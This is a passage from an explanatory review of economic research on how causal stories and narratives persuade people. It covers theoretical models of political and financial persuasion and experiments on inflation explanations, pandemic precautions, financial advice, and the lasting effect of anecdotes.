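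The popularity of negative news seems to contradict the theory. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that bad news can be dramatic, and that exaggerating a problem makes a proposed solution seem more valuable. A channel might exaggerate a military threat and then present intervention as the way to remove it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since both cheerful and alarming coverage would then fit it. A proper test would measure whether people feel more hopeful after hearing the proposed solution. The theory also assumes that people choose stories for hope. Most participants in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment did not, although choosing what to read may be different from choosing advice to act on.

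### Taking credit for keeping others out

Politicians can use a false story to keep a popular policy that produces bad results. In *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, Kfir Eliaz, Simone Galperti and Ran Spiegler show how they can do this by claiming good results come from excluding a social group. In the paper's model, politicians seeking office offer platforms that each combine a policy, a coalition of groups and a story, and the platform that mobilises the most support wins. A group's support is how much it likes the policy itself multiplied by how likely it thinks a good outcome is.

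Suppose that emissions fall whenever a carbon tax is in force and never otherwise, and that everyone wants them to fall. An urban party's supporters have a raw liking of 1 for the tax and 2 for having no tax. A rural party's supporters have a raw liking of 3 for having no tax and less than 1 for the tax. In the long run, three platforms each prevail a third of the time:

| Party in power | Policy | Story | Believed chance that emissions fall | Raw liking | Support |
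|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Tax | The tax cuts emissions | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Rural | No tax | Outside forces determine emissions | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| Urban | No tax | Emissions fall when the rural party is out of power | 50% | 2 | 1 |

The urban party has the tax in force for half its time in office, so emissions have fallen half the time when the rural party was out of power. The correlation is real, but the tax causes the fall in emissions. By crediting the rural party's absence, the urban party can follow the same policy as its rival and still give its supporters hope. If people heard only the true story, nobody would mobilise behind a platform without the tax, and the tax would always be in force. Neither false story can entirely replace the true one, because each depends on memories of periods when the tax was in force.

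When there are more groups, coalitions can blame more of their rivals. In one of the paper's examples, the centre governs with one right-wing faction and credits good results to keeping the other out, although both factions support the same policy. The coalition gives up the excluded faction's support in exchange for stronger belief among those who remain. Coalitions don't credit good results to the groups they include, because any group that could be credited this way would always be in power, so its presence couldn't explain why results vary.

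Political fragmentation can therefore harm everyone. Suppose the groups willing to support the tax have a total raw liking of 2 for the tax and 3 for no tax, and the groups opposed to it have a total raw liking of 3 for no tax. By the paper's formula, the tax is in force 2/(3 + 3), or 33%, of the time. If every camp splits into three factions, the share falls to 2/(3 + 2 × 3), or 22%. But it returns to 33% if coalitions can also blame any combination of factions within a camp. Blaming one small faction then becomes less convincing, because that faction has often been out of power when results were bad.

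A conflict of interests could explain why a coalition excludes groups that want a different policy, but not why it excludes a group that wants the same policy and would add support. Politicians might exclude such a group to share the benefits of office among fewer people, but then they would have no particular reason to tell voters that the exclusion improves public results.

The theory also gives a less favourable view of *retrospective voting*, in which voters reward or punish parties for what happened while they were in office. Political scientists usually regard this as healthy because it makes governments accountable and helps voters select competent ones. The paper assumes that policy alone determines results, so a party's record is no evidence of its competence. If some parties do govern better, the story the paper calls false would be partly true.

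The 2022 version of the paper contains no empirical test. It quotes press coverage of American inflation, in which some people blamed government spending, others supply problems or corporations, and others simply the party in power. The paper does not claim that its model fits this case. A test would need to compare periods when the same party followed different policies and check whether voters credited the policy or the party.

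### Populists who benefit from other people's success

Candidates can benefit from a wrong model that voters already hold, without anyone inventing a story. In *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, Levy, Razin and Young (2021) consider two groups of voters who want the same outcome but disagree about which policies affect it. One group overlooks some policies that matter, and Levy and colleagues interpret its simpler view as populist. Each group has a candidate who would carry out its preferred policies, and the group that thinks it has more to lose from the other's policies wins the election.

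In their example, policing and social programmes both reduce crime, but the populists believe that only policing does. Suppose each unit of either policy improves public safety by 1, and the squares of the amounts spent on the two policies must add up to at most 1. The mainstream party does best by spending 0.71 on each, for a total benefit of 1.41. The populists spend 1 on policing and nothing on social programmes, for a total benefit of 1.

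While the mainstream party governs, the populists see 0.71 units of policing apparently produce a benefit of 1.41. If this continued long enough, they would conclude that each unit of policing was worth 2, and that they could get a benefit of 2 by spending everything on it. They come to power because of their enthusiasm. Once they govern, they gradually learn from their own results that policing is worth less than they thought, and the mainstream party returns to power.

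In the long run, the populists believe that a unit of policing is worth about 1.41, and they govern about 41% of the time. They expect a benefit of 1.41 when they are in power but see only 1, and they expect 1 when the mainstream party is in power but see 1.41. These errors offset, so the populists never learn the true value of policing. The average benefit is about 12% lower than if the mainstream party always governed.

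The populist candidate gains office because opponents' policies work. Populist voters may also conclude that the mainstream party is corrupt, because it spends money on social programmes they think are useless. If the policies populists leave out are more important, populists govern less often, but they exaggerate the value of their own policies more when they do govern.

*The Political Economy of Populism* (Guriev and Papaioannou, 2022) reviews research on other causes of populism, including the 2008–09 financial crisis, austerity, immigration and social media. Levy and colleagues predict that good results under a mainstream government can make voters more confident in the populists' simple solution, whereas such results should weaken populism if it is only a response to hardship. Bad luck distinguishes the theories less clearly, because in Levy and colleagues' theory it hurts whichever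 party is in power, so it can bring populists to office or remove them.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the theory with Peter Enns's research on American attitudes to crime. Support for tough policies fell between 1950 and 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then fell until 2010, and changes in imprisonment followed a similar pattern. These trends resemble the cycles the theory predicts, but they don't test its mechanism. To test it, researchers would have to show that people became more confident in policing because social programmes were also reducing crime.

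The cycles would disappear if the populists allowed for an unknown baseline level of safety, because they could then attribute the extra benefit under the mainstream party to that baseline. Levy and colleagues find that the cycles return if the resources available to governments vary over time, because mainstream spending on both policies then rises and falls together.

### Parties that compete by supplying models

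Izzo, Martin and Callander (2023), in *Ideological Competition*, give the parties a more active role. Their voter has no model of her own and can only choose between the two that the parties offer. She sees a record of past policies and results, which really follow the rule

result = slope × policy + random variation.

Policies are numbers, positive if right-wing and negative if left-wing. Each party proposes a slope, and the voter adopts the one that fits the record better. A higher slope makes right-wing policies look better, so the right-wing party wants her to believe the slope is high and the left-wing party wants her to believe it is low.

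Too much exaggeration would make a party's model fit badly. But neither party knows how the voter has experienced the current policy, so both can take some risk. In equilibrium, their proposals are equally far above and below the slope they expect to fit best, and the gap between them is

gap ≈ 2.5 × standard deviation of the random variation × size of current policy / sum of all squared policies.

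Suppose the standard deviation and the current policy are both 1. If four past policies were also 1 in size, the gap is 2.5/5 = 0.5. If they were only 0.5, the gap is 2.5/2 = 1.25. Parties disagree more about how policy works after a period of moderate policy, because moderate policies lead to similar results whatever the slope.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, opposing persuaders can return an audience to its prior by saying that the data were inevitable. The voter here has no prior and hears only two models, so competition leaves her with one of two exaggerations. The proposed models approach the truth only as the record becomes very long.

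Parties can exaggerate more by citing other causes. For example, if right-wing governments happened to be in office during global recessions, the right-wing party could say that recessions do great damage and that its policies prevented worse. Izzo and colleagues find that when publicising such a cause is costly, parties do so only if it correlates strongly enough with policy. A longer record of policy narrows the disagreement between parties, but information about more possible causes usually widens it.

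One of the examples Izzo and colleagues give comes from the American South after the Civil War. Black men gained political rights as government corruption was rising for other reasons. White Southern Democrats blamed the corruption on Black political power, and that belief helped them reverse those rights. The example shows how politicians can exploit a coincidence, but Izzo and colleagues do not test their prediction about moderate policy.

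Other theories also predict polarisation, so evidence of it alone would not be enough to support Izzo and colleagues' theory. Bonomi (2024), in *Divide and Diverge*, argues that even identical parties can gain from polarising voters. Vaeth (2025), in *Rational Voter Learning, Issue Alignment, and Polarization*, finds that rational voters who choose what to learn can become polarised, and that polarisation grows as information gets easier to get. A better test would compare issues on which past policies were all moderate with issues on which some were extreme. If Izzo and colleagues are right, parties should disagree more about cause and effect where policy has been moderate, even if information is equally easy to get on both kinds of issue.

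## Do people adopt models the way the theories say?

People favour stories that fit the facts, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, but they rarely replace one model completely with another. Few choose the more hopeful story when they can check it, and many draw a false conclusion from the data before anyone tries to persuade them. The evidence comes from online and laboratory experiments that paid people for good decisions.

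### Does a better fit persuade more people?

Barron and Fries tested the fit rule with a game much like the startup example. An investor sees whether a company succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. He knows that its chief executive changed once and that each executive served at least two of those years. Each executive's success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The more accurately the investor estimates the current executive's rate, the better his chance of a bonus.

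An adviser sent each investor a story made up of three numbers: the year of the change, the old executive's rate and the current executive's rate. A third of the advisers gained from a high estimate, a third from a low one and a third from an accurate one. Investors knew this, but not which kind of adviser they had.

In one version, 180 advisers knew the true rates, while in another, a different 180 saw only the record that their investors saw. A fully strategic investor would have ignored the uninformed advisers, since they had no extra information. But investors whose uninformed adviser wanted a high estimate guessed 4 percentage points higher than those whose adviser gained from accuracy. When the adviser wanted a low estimate, they guessed 5.6 points lower. The effects were slightly larger with informed advisers. In both versions, investors' guesses shifted by about half as much as the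 advisers had biased their claims.

The advisers also adjusted the parts of the story that didn't affect anyone's pay. In one of Barron and Fries's illustrations, the old executive's true rate is 66%, the current one's is 50%, and the change comes after year six. An adviser who wants a high estimate can move the change back to year three, so that the current executive gets credit for more good years. She can then claim 33% for the old executive and 72% for the current one. Real advisers who wanted a high estimate also understated the old executive's rate, by 3 points if they knew the truth and by 5 if they didn't.

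To test whether fit itself persuades, Barron and Fries added a computer adviser and had investors choose between its story and a human's. The computer always gave the true current rate, but its other two numbers were sometimes the best-fitting ones and sometimes random. Over 720 choices, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to pick the human's story when these numbers were the best-fitting ones than when they were random. This is the strongest evidence for the fit rule, because the computer's claim about the current rate was the same either way. Human advisers who faced a better-fitting rival also told better-fitting and less biased stories, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam predict.

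In a separate round, the computer gave the complete true process, and investors still chose the human's story 49% of the time. As in the startup example, a story written after the events can fit them better than the truth does. But investors choosing at random would have done about as well, and a third of the human advisers wanted them to be accurate, so we can't infer much about skill at deception from this figure alone.

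The effect of fit was also more gradual than the theory predicts. Barron and Fries estimate that even the best-fitting story possible would beat the worst only about 80% of the time, whereas in the theory an investor never adopts a story that fits worse than his own. In another version of the experiment, 90 investors gave their own reading of the record before they heard the adviser's. For each additional point of difference between the adviser's claim and their own estimate, they moved about 0.5 points toward her claim if her story fitted better than theirs and 0.27 points if it fitted worse, compared with the theory's predictions of 1 and 0.

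If Pat were as inconsistent as these investors, he would accept about 45% of the time the claim that a high return proves the fund is good, even though it fits worse than his own model. The index-fund seller's claim that high returns always happen would beat the broker's best story only about 71% of the time. After Pat heard both stories, his confidence would average 31% instead of returning to 20%.

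A poor explanation can persuade people less than no explanation. Barron and Fries showed 180 investors an adviser's full story and another 180 only her claim about the current rate. On average, the explanations made no difference. The worst-fitting ones left investors about 3 points further from the claim than no explanation would have, while the best-fitting ones brought them less than 1 point closer. Irrelevant details can also weaken a message. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) found that they pushed people's beliefs towards maximal uncertainty.

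Fit is a precise number in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, but people may judge it more crudely. Ambuehl and Thysen gave participants up to 18 charts to consult. Three fifths of participants reliably rejected models that the data contradicted. Another fifth noticed contradictions that showed up in a simple correlation between two variables, but missed those that appeared only when a chart held a third variable fixed. The last fifth made no consistent use of the data.

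When both models were wrong, people tended to choose the one with fewer false correlations, even when the other recommended a better investment. Few looked at the chart of investment against payoff, which would have let them judge the best investment without any model.

Someone who checks only the direction of a relationship would be easier to fool in some ways and harder in others. If Pat did this, he would accept the broker's claim that good funds always have high years and bad ones never do, because good funds do have more of them. But he would reject any claim that a high year proves a fund is bad.

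### Three protections that failed

Barron and Fries then tried three ways of protecting investors from informed advisers, each with 90 investors and 90 advisers. In the original version, investors who met a self-interested adviser missed the true rate by 15.3 points on average. The three changes had these effects:

- Telling investors what their adviser stood to gain reduced the error by 0.7 points.
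- Asking them for their own reading of the record first, which should have given them a better default model, increased it by 0.5 points.
- Hiding the record from the adviser, so that she could no longer fit a story to it, reduced it by 0.1 points.

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates make a reduction of more than about 3 points unlikely.

Disclosure made investors more sceptical. But about 30% of the stories from self-interested advisers were true, and investors couldn't tell which ones. Disclosure reduced investors' error by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied and increased it by about 2.4 points when she had told the truth, although the increase may be due to chance.

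More surprisingly, hiding the record made no difference, although in the theory a persuader gains by seeing the data before choosing a story. But these advisers still knew the true rates, so investors had good reason to listen to them even when their stories fitted the data badly.

Uninformed advisers would allow a cleaner test, because investors lose less by ignoring them. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) registers an experiment of this kind with 720 planned participants. One group learns the adviser's incentives. Another also reads that self-interested advisers may bias their messages, and gets an on-screen reminder of whether its adviser has a conflict of interest. With that many participants, the experiment has a good chance of detecting a fall in the persuasion effect from 4.8 points to about 2. The registration gives no results, so we don't yet know whether an explicit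 warning works better than disclosure alone.

### The models people make for themselves

Some theories assume that the audience has no model until someone supplies one. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, found that most people form one as soon as they see data. They showed participants a table of 16 rows, which came down to this:

| Choice | Outcome | Symbol | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
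| Blue | On | Triangle | 4 |
| Blue | Off | Other | 4 |
| Green | On | Other | 4 |
| Green | Off | Other | 4 |

Participants decided how often to choose blue. They earned $1 if the outcome was on, minus a penalty that grew as their choice moved away from 50%. The outcome was on half the time with either colour, so the best choice was 50%. But only about a quarter of the 1,527 online participants chose between 48% and 52%. Half favoured blue and a quarter favoured green.

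They then read a story about the table. The lever story pointed out that triangles appear only with blue and that the outcome is always on when there is a triangle, and recommended more blue. The opportunity story pointed out that without a triangle, blue always leads to off, and recommended more green. Both describe the table accurately. By Eliaz and Spiegler's formula, someone who believed the lever story would choose blue 75% of the time. Someone who believed the opportunity story would choose it between 22% and 41% of the time, depending on what outcome they assumed would follow green with a triangle, a combination that never occurs.

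The two stories moved people in opposite directions, but by less than the formula predicts. On average, those who read the lever story chose blue 18 points more often than those who read the opportunity story. Results were similar among 103 students in a laboratory.

Some people would probably follow any advice, so Charles and Kendall also showed everyone the lever story next to a table that didn't contain the pattern. Nearly half of the online participants still moved towards blue, as did 27% of the students. Excluding these people made little difference to the main result. The lever story even worked on a table in which blue cut the chance of a good outcome from 67% to 33%. Many people who read the story chose blue more than half the time, although the best share was 25%.

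How far a story moved people depended on what they already believed. Those who started near 50% moved about 10 points towards blue after the lever story and 8 points towards green after the opportunity story. People who already favoured the colour a story supported hardly moved, while those who favoured the other colour moved 21 points. The lever story seemed more persuasive overall only because more people had favoured blue from the start.

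Charles and Kendall then asked 201 people to write advice for later participants and paid them for each reader who found it helpful. For the table above, 37% gave correct advice, about as many gave false causal advice, and the rest gave advice too vague to classify. Lever stories made up 14.5% of all the answers and opportunity stories 2%.

When the table contained no correlations, lever stories almost disappeared, but 23% of people still recommended one colour without giving such a story. Correlations therefore explain the elaborate false stories better than they explain false advice in general. False stories can evidently spread without anyone trying to deceive, since most of these writers followed their own advice, and the lever stories among the winning entries influenced 401 later participants about as strongly as the researchers' versions had.

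People did better in other experiments. Ambuehl and Thysen cite work by Frechette and colleagues in which about three fifths of participants could work out from a list of observations how three variables were connected. A supplied model can also improve people's reasoning. When people judge what a positive mammogram means, they often neglect how rare breast cancer is. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made this mistake less often after learning that benign cysts can cause false positives.

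The theories' predictions change when people form their own models. If Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver starts with a false lever story instead of the truth, an honest adviser has to displace that story, which may fit the data quite well. Eliaz and Spiegler's two camps would also no longer compete on equal terms. In the sanctions example, the doves would have an advantage because people more often think of their kind of story for themselves.

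### One model or several?

Selecting the best-fitting model and averaging over several can lead to very different beliefs. Suppose a ball comes from one of two equally likely carts, each holding two equally likely urns, X and Y. In the first cart, 80% of the balls in X and 40% of those in Y are purple. In the second, the figures are 10% and 50%.

The chance of drawing a purple ball is 60% from the first cart and 30% from the second. Someone who sees a purple ball and selects the better-fitting model therefore assumes it came from the first cart and becomes 67% sure of X. Someone who averages the models gives the first cart two thirds of the weight and stays at 50%. If the ball is orange, the second cart fits better, so the selector becomes 64% sure of X, while the averager again stays at 50%. The selector therefore becomes more confident of X whichever colour appears, and Aina's persuader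 exploits this.

Two experiments with carts or bags of this kind gave different results about which rule is more common. Selecting was the most common rule in Aina and Schneider's experiment, but *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) classified more than 60% of participants as averagers and only about 17% as selectors. Qiao's participants had to work out what each model implied, whereas Aina and Schneider's were given two ready-made answers, which may have encouraged them to pick one. The classification also depends on how the researcher treats careless answers. When Qiao allowed some types of participant to answer more erratically than others, the share of selectors rose to about a third.

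People who hear rival causal stories usually believe both to some extent. When Charles and Kendall asked participants how likely each of two competing stories was to be true, 92% gave some weight to both. The more weight people gave to the lever story, the more often they chose blue. However, 40% of the pairs of answers added up to more than 100%, so many people may have rated each story separately rather than as alternatives.

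When these people heard both stories, their average choice fell between those that each story produced alone, but they weren't averaging as Bayes' rule requires either. The lever story fits the 16 rows about four times as well as the opportunity story and implies higher earnings, 54 cents a round against at most 49, so people who selected by fit or by hope should have ignored the opportunity story. A Bayesian who considered only these two stories should have almost ignored it too, because Charles and Kendall had said that the table summarised thousands of observations, and over so many the lever story's advantage in fit would be overwhelming. People seem to have compromised between the two stories without thinking much about how well each one fitted.

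The same tendency appeared with real topics. Charles and Kendall gave 200 Republicans and Democrats a lever story and an opportunity story about each of ten subjects. On guns, for example, one story was that arming citizens puts guns in the hands of criminals and makes the public less safe, and the other was that it protects the public against armed criminals. In 94% of cases, people thought both stories applied at least some of the time. But Charles and Kendall asked how often each story holds, so someone could reasonably believe that arming citizens helps in some places and harms in others.

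In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) have registered an experiment that should help settle this. It tests whether each person's beliefs are consistent with a single causal graph or a mixture of several.

Averaging would weaken the most striking predictions of two theories. The contradictory stories in Aina's theory work only on selectors, whom Qiao estimates to be between a sixth and a third of the audience. In Eliaz and Spiegler's sanctions example, if the public gave both stories equal weight, the stories' errors would almost cancel out. With *k* = 1, the public would settle on a single policy of about 0.51, close to its ideal of 0.5, and the two opposing camps would disappear.

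In the averaging that Schwartzstein and Sunderam considered, people still give more weight to models that fit better. If people instead compromise without regard to fit, a persuader can gain just by getting a story heard, even one that fits worse than what the audience already believes.

### Does hope decide?

In Ambuehl and Thysen's main experiment, only about a fifth of participants ever chose a model because of the payoff it predicted, and nearly all of them did so cautiously, to avoid the worst possible result. When participants had no data, a third chose the model with the highest predicted payoff, probably by mistake. Each adviser predicted the payoff from following his own advice and from following his rival's. In a further test, many people who saw payoffs in this form chose options that were worse whichever adviser was right. This suggests that they misunderstood the predictions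 rather than deliberately choosing the most hopeful one.

In Charles and Kendall's experiment, someone who acted fully on the lever story lost only about 4 cents on average, so the stakes were closer to those of a single voter. Even so, people who also heard a less hopeful story didn't simply follow the lever story.

Qiao tested the effect of wishes more directly by paying participants more when the ball came from urn X, whatever they had guessed. Their belief in X rose by 1.7 points on average, with a rise of 8.4 points among selectors and only 0.5 among averagers. Qiao argues that a wish can make a selector switch models, which changes the belief a lot, while an averager only shifts some weight between models.

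If so, wishes should matter most when two models fit almost equally well. The results were in that direction but were not statistically significant. Selectors also gave more extreme answers on a problem where both rules imply the same belief, so part of the difference between the groups may come from a general tendency to give extreme answers.

If people's wishes affected which story they adopted only when the stories fit the facts about equally well, that would not be enough to sustain Eliaz and Spiegler's two camps. In the sanctions example, the doves' story fits the record so much better that people who checked would reject the hawks' story even if they slightly preferred its conclusion.

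Caution would weaken both camps, because a cautious public would choose an even mix of sanctions and restraint, at least until its own choices changed the record. With *k* = 1 and the record that keeps the two camps in balance, each camp's policy has only a 47% chance of bringing down the regime if the other camp's story is true. The even mix has a 53% chance under either story.

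## How do stories shift beliefs about the real economy and survive correction?

Giving Americans one explanation of recent inflation rather than another changed their inflation forecasts by roughly half a percentage point, and the change was still there a day later. People also remember vivid accounts of single cases better than statistics, and they don't completely discard an account even after learning that it was about something else.

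"Story" can mean a vivid account of a single case, called an *anecdote* from here on, or an interpretation of data, called an *explanation*. If a friend tells Pat about a fund manager who spotted a bargain and doubled her clients' money, the anecdote gives Pat one more piece of data. If the friend tells him that high returns are mostly luck, the explanation gives him a way to interpret data. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) make the same distinction in *Learning From False Stories*. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory and Eliaz and Spiegler's are both about explanations.

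### How Americans explained inflation

Inflation in the United States reached 6.2% in late 2021 and 9.1% by June 2022. For *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 households in each of five months during the rise. They also surveyed 111 academic economists at the start. Research assistants turned each written explanation of the increase into a causal graph. If someone wrote that the pandemic had disrupted supply chains and left firms short of workers, the assistants drew arrows from the pandemic to both problems and from each problem to inflation. About nine in ten households gave a causal answer.

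Households and economists named very different causes in November 2021:

| Cause | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Supply chain problems | 30% | 58% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Price gouging by companies | 8% | 0% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |

Among those who mentioned any cause on the supply or demand side, 77% of economists mentioned both sides, compared with 34% of households. Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame mismanagement by the government, which Democrats then led. These answers fit the theories in which parties compete by supplying explanations, but we can't tell from the survey whether voters got their explanations from politicians or reached them on their own.

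The graphs are better evidence of which causes people had in mind than of how they connected them. Two assistants read each answer independently, and when one drew an arrow between two factors, the other did so 77% of the time. But Ambuehl and colleagues report that the two drew exactly the same graph for only 51% of answers. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it 21% of the time. This seriously limits the graphs' use in testing Eliaz and Spiegler's theory, because a lever story and an opportunity story can contain the same variables and differ only in their arrows. Asking people to draw the graphs themselves may not help, since Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which such drawings predicted neither people's choices nor their stated probabilities.

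### From explanations to forecasts

People's forecasts varied with their explanations. Those who blamed government mismanagement expected inflation over the next year to be 1.2 percentage points higher than otherwise similar people did. Those who mentioned pent-up demand, the spending that people had put off during lockdowns, expected inflation five years ahead to be 0.6 points lower. But the explanations may not have caused the forecasts. Someone who distrusts the government might both blame it for past inflation and expect it to fail again, and someone with a gloomy forecast might look for someone to blame.

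Andre and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they randomly assigned explanations to participants. In April 2022, 2,397 people read either that pent-up demand had raised inflation, that the energy crisis had, or no explanation. The texts didn't say how long inflation would last. People who read no explanation forecast 8.3% inflation on average. Those who read about pent-up demand forecast 0.7 percentage points less, and the difference was still 0.6 points among the 1,329 participants who returned the next day. The energy explanation left forecasts unchanged, perhaps because people were already thinking about energy prices.

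In June, another 1,069 people read either that loose monetary policy had caused the inflation or that the energy crisis had. The central bank had by then raised interest rates, so people who blamed loose policy had a reason to expect lower inflation. Their inflation forecasts were 0.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, and 0.6 points lower a day later.

A third experiment tested more directly whether a model changes how people interpret data. Its 997 participants read an explanation that blamed inflation on either government spending or the energy crisis, then saw a professional forecast that federal spending would either fall by 4% or rise by 6%. Among people who had read the spending explanation, those who saw the higher forecast expected 1.8 points more inflation than those who saw the lower one. Among people who had read the energy explanation, the difference was only 0.3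 points, which could easily be chance. The energy group had changed its expectations about spending at least as much as the spending group, so the two groups drew different conclusions about inflation from the same news.

These results support the basic premise of model persuasion, but they don't test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's fit rule, because nobody had to choose between two explanations. The texts also truthfully cited economists as believing the explanation. A rational reader could treat their opinion as evidence, so the experiments supplied some information along with the interpretation.

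The survey answers fit less well with the idea that people choose the most hopeful story. In the April experiment, only 3% of those who had read no explanation mentioned pent-up demand, the most comforting explanation, when they gave their own the next day. Government mismanagement was a far more popular explanation in the earlier surveys, and it was associated with the highest forecasts. Eliaz and Spiegler could reply that people choose a story together with a policy, and that someone who blames the government can hope to replace it, but the survey didn't measure that hope.

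### Advice from someone with something to sell

Nobody in the inflation experiments had an obvious interest in what the participants believed. Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, studied a situation more like Pat's meeting with the broker. They collected their data in Boston-area laboratories in 2012. Financial advisers helped write two video scripts, which actors performed. One recommended diversified, low-fee index funds, and the other recommended picking promising industries. Both used accurate but selective figures, so viewers again got some new data along with the explanation.

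Participants rated advice lower when it contradicted what they already believed, but they still moved towards it. At the end they chose a fund, knowing that they might win $3,000 invested in it. Among people who had initially favoured active investment, those who watched the index-fund video were 58 percentage points more likely to choose an index fund than those who watched the active-investment video. Among people who had initially favoured index funds, the active-investment video made them 47 points more likely to choose an active fund. These effects are large, but participants had little to lose by following either video, because each index fund on offer had an active counterpart with about the same risk and return after fees.

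People who knew more about finance changed their beliefs only after the index-fund video, while those who knew less responded about equally to both videos. This would follow from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory if the first group had a good default model and the second had hardly any. The first group may also simply have recognised the standard academic advice.

Viewers took some account of the adviser's motives. On a scale from −4 to +4, their beliefs moved 0.8 points further towards the recommendation when the adviser said he earned a flat fee than when he said he earned commission. In Barron and Fries's experiment, disclosure also made investors more sceptical, but it barely improved their estimates. Schoar and Sun find more scepticism too, but this doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

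### Changing explanations during the pandemic

Outside experiments, people hear rival explanations for months and can change their minds repeatedly. In the pandemic study mentioned earlier, people kept switching between beliefs about precautions. *Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2024), a later and more detailed version of that study, uses answers from 8,628 Americans over as many as 29 survey rounds between March 2020 and July 2021. It represents "this precaution works" and "this precaution makes no difference" as two causal graphs, one with an arrow from the precaution to infection and one without.

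About two thirds of participants changed their minds at least once about whether avoiding restaurants and bars was effective. The average was 3.6 changes per person. People were more likely to believe it was effective when they thought the risk of infection was high. People who followed both public health officials and Fox News, where some hosts cast doubt on precautions, switched more often than people who followed only one.

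A drop in risk could also have changed how people understood the question, since a precaution achieves little when there is little danger. To check, Angrisani and colleagues told people that an unvaccinated person's risk of tetanus was about 1 in 8.5 million, then asked whether the tetanus vaccine was effective. About 75% still said it was, which suggests that people answer such questions by judging how well the precaution works in general, whatever the current risk.

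Ordinary learning doesn't easily explain so much switching, because it should make beliefs settle as evidence accumulates. Angrisani and colleagues instead assume, like Eliaz and Spiegler, that many people adopt whichever account implies a better outcome for them, as in the earlier face mask example.

Their version of the theory of hope accounts for about 62% of the variation over time in how many people avoided restaurants. A version in which everyone always believes that avoiding restaurants works accounts for about as much, because people have more reason to stay at home when the risk is higher. The behaviour is therefore no reason to prefer the theory of hope. The changes in beliefs are better evidence for it, because the alternative can't produce them. But people might also have kept switching between accounts if they judged each one by how well it fitted the last few weeks.

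Angrisani and colleagues estimate that infections would have been 2.5% to 4.6% lower if everyone who doubted the precautions had believed in them, and 24% lower if everyone had taken all eight precautions for the whole period. Both estimates depend on correlations between what people did and whether they later reported an infection. In the same data, among people who were alike in the other seven precautions, those who washed their hands were somewhat more likely to report an infection later. This is probably due more to other differences between people who washed their hands and people who didn't than to any effect of washing.

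### Why anecdotes outlast statistics

In most theories of model persuasion, people have the data in front of them when they choose a model, but in real life they often have to remember it. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product, participants read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read an anecdote, which was a single review with a description of the experience behind it. In one, a diner called Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter. For a third product, they received no information.

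A day later, the statistics' average effect on people's estimates had shrunk by 73%, and the anecdotes' by 33%. People's first estimates already reflected how strong they thought an anecdote was as evidence, so the difference in fading must come from memory.

Most of the difference came from people forgetting the information altogether. They failed to recall the statistic in 73% of cases and the anecdote in 39%. When they remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was good or bad, its effect had faded about equally for the statistic and the anecdote.

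Graeber and colleagues argue that details make an anecdote easier to tell apart from other memories. The gap between anecdotes and statistics grew when participants had to keep track of more products, and anecdotes faded faster when they resembled one another. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they read a statistic made the statistic's effect last longer, although it didn't change their first estimate.

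If Pat has forgotten a fund's ten-year average but remembers an anecdote about its brilliant manager, the broker's story only has to fit the anecdote. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule could correctly describe how Pat chooses between models and still overstate how much the full record protects him. Aina's theory can accommodate this case more easily, since the adviser in it has to prepare stories for clients with different memories.

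### What remains after a correction

Musolff and colleagues tested whether people can discard an anecdote when they know they should. Their 1,500 participants estimated what percentage of analysts had a positive view of each of four invented companies. Every percentage was equally likely at the start, so the best guess was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation for each company. For two of the companies, it came with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leaders. Participants made an estimate and then learned whether the recommendation was really about that company or about a different one. If it wasn't about that company, the best estimate was 50% again.

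After people learned that a bare recommendation was about another company, their estimates were still 1.3 percentage points from 50% in the direction of the recommendation. When the recommendation had come with an anecdote, they were 4.2 points away. In four further experiments, once people knew the information was irrelevant, bare recommendations had almost no effect on their estimates, while anecdotes still moved them by 2.3 to 4.3 points. In one of these experiments, people were told that the information was irrelevant before they saw it, and the anecdote still moved estimates by 3.5 points.

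The tone of the anecdote seems to matter. Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise or criticism with a bland description of a software company's offices, products and clients. The description added only 0.9 points to the effect of the bare recommendation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the margin of error reaches 2.4 points, as much as the original anecdotes added when people read them as text. The result suggests that neutral anecdotes have a smaller lasting effect, but doesn't rule out an equal one.

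In another experiment, people who had read an irrelevant anecdote said they could picture the company more vividly than people who had seen only an irrelevant recommendation. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice matched the direction of the discarded information about twice as strongly. They were also slightly more confident in their estimates, which were less accurate.

Among participants who denied having used the irrelevant anecdote, it added 0.9 points to the effect of the bare recommendation, about a third of what it added in the full sample. Musolff and colleagues read this as a sign that anecdotes can influence people without their knowledge. The evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Most of the effect came from people who knew that the anecdote had influenced them and still didn't fully correct for it.

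This experiment withdrew a piece of data, whereas Andre and colleagues never withdrew the explanations they had supplied. We therefore don't know whether withdrawing those explanations would have returned inflation forecasts to their original levels.

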